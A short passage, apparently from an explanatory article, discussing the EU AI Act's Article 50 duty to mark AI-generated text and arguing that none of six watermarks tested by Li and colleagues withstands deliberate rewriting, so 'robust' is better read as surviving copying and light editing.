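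These limits matter for the European Union's AI Act, because Article 50 requires providers to mark generated text in a machine-readable format, using methods that are "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible". The text adopted in 2024 applies this duty from August 2, 2026, although the European Commission later proposed more time for systems already on the market. None of the six watermarks that Li and colleagues tested would qualify if "robust" meant surviving deliberate rewriting, so for text the duty makes more sense as a requirement that marks survive copying and light editing.
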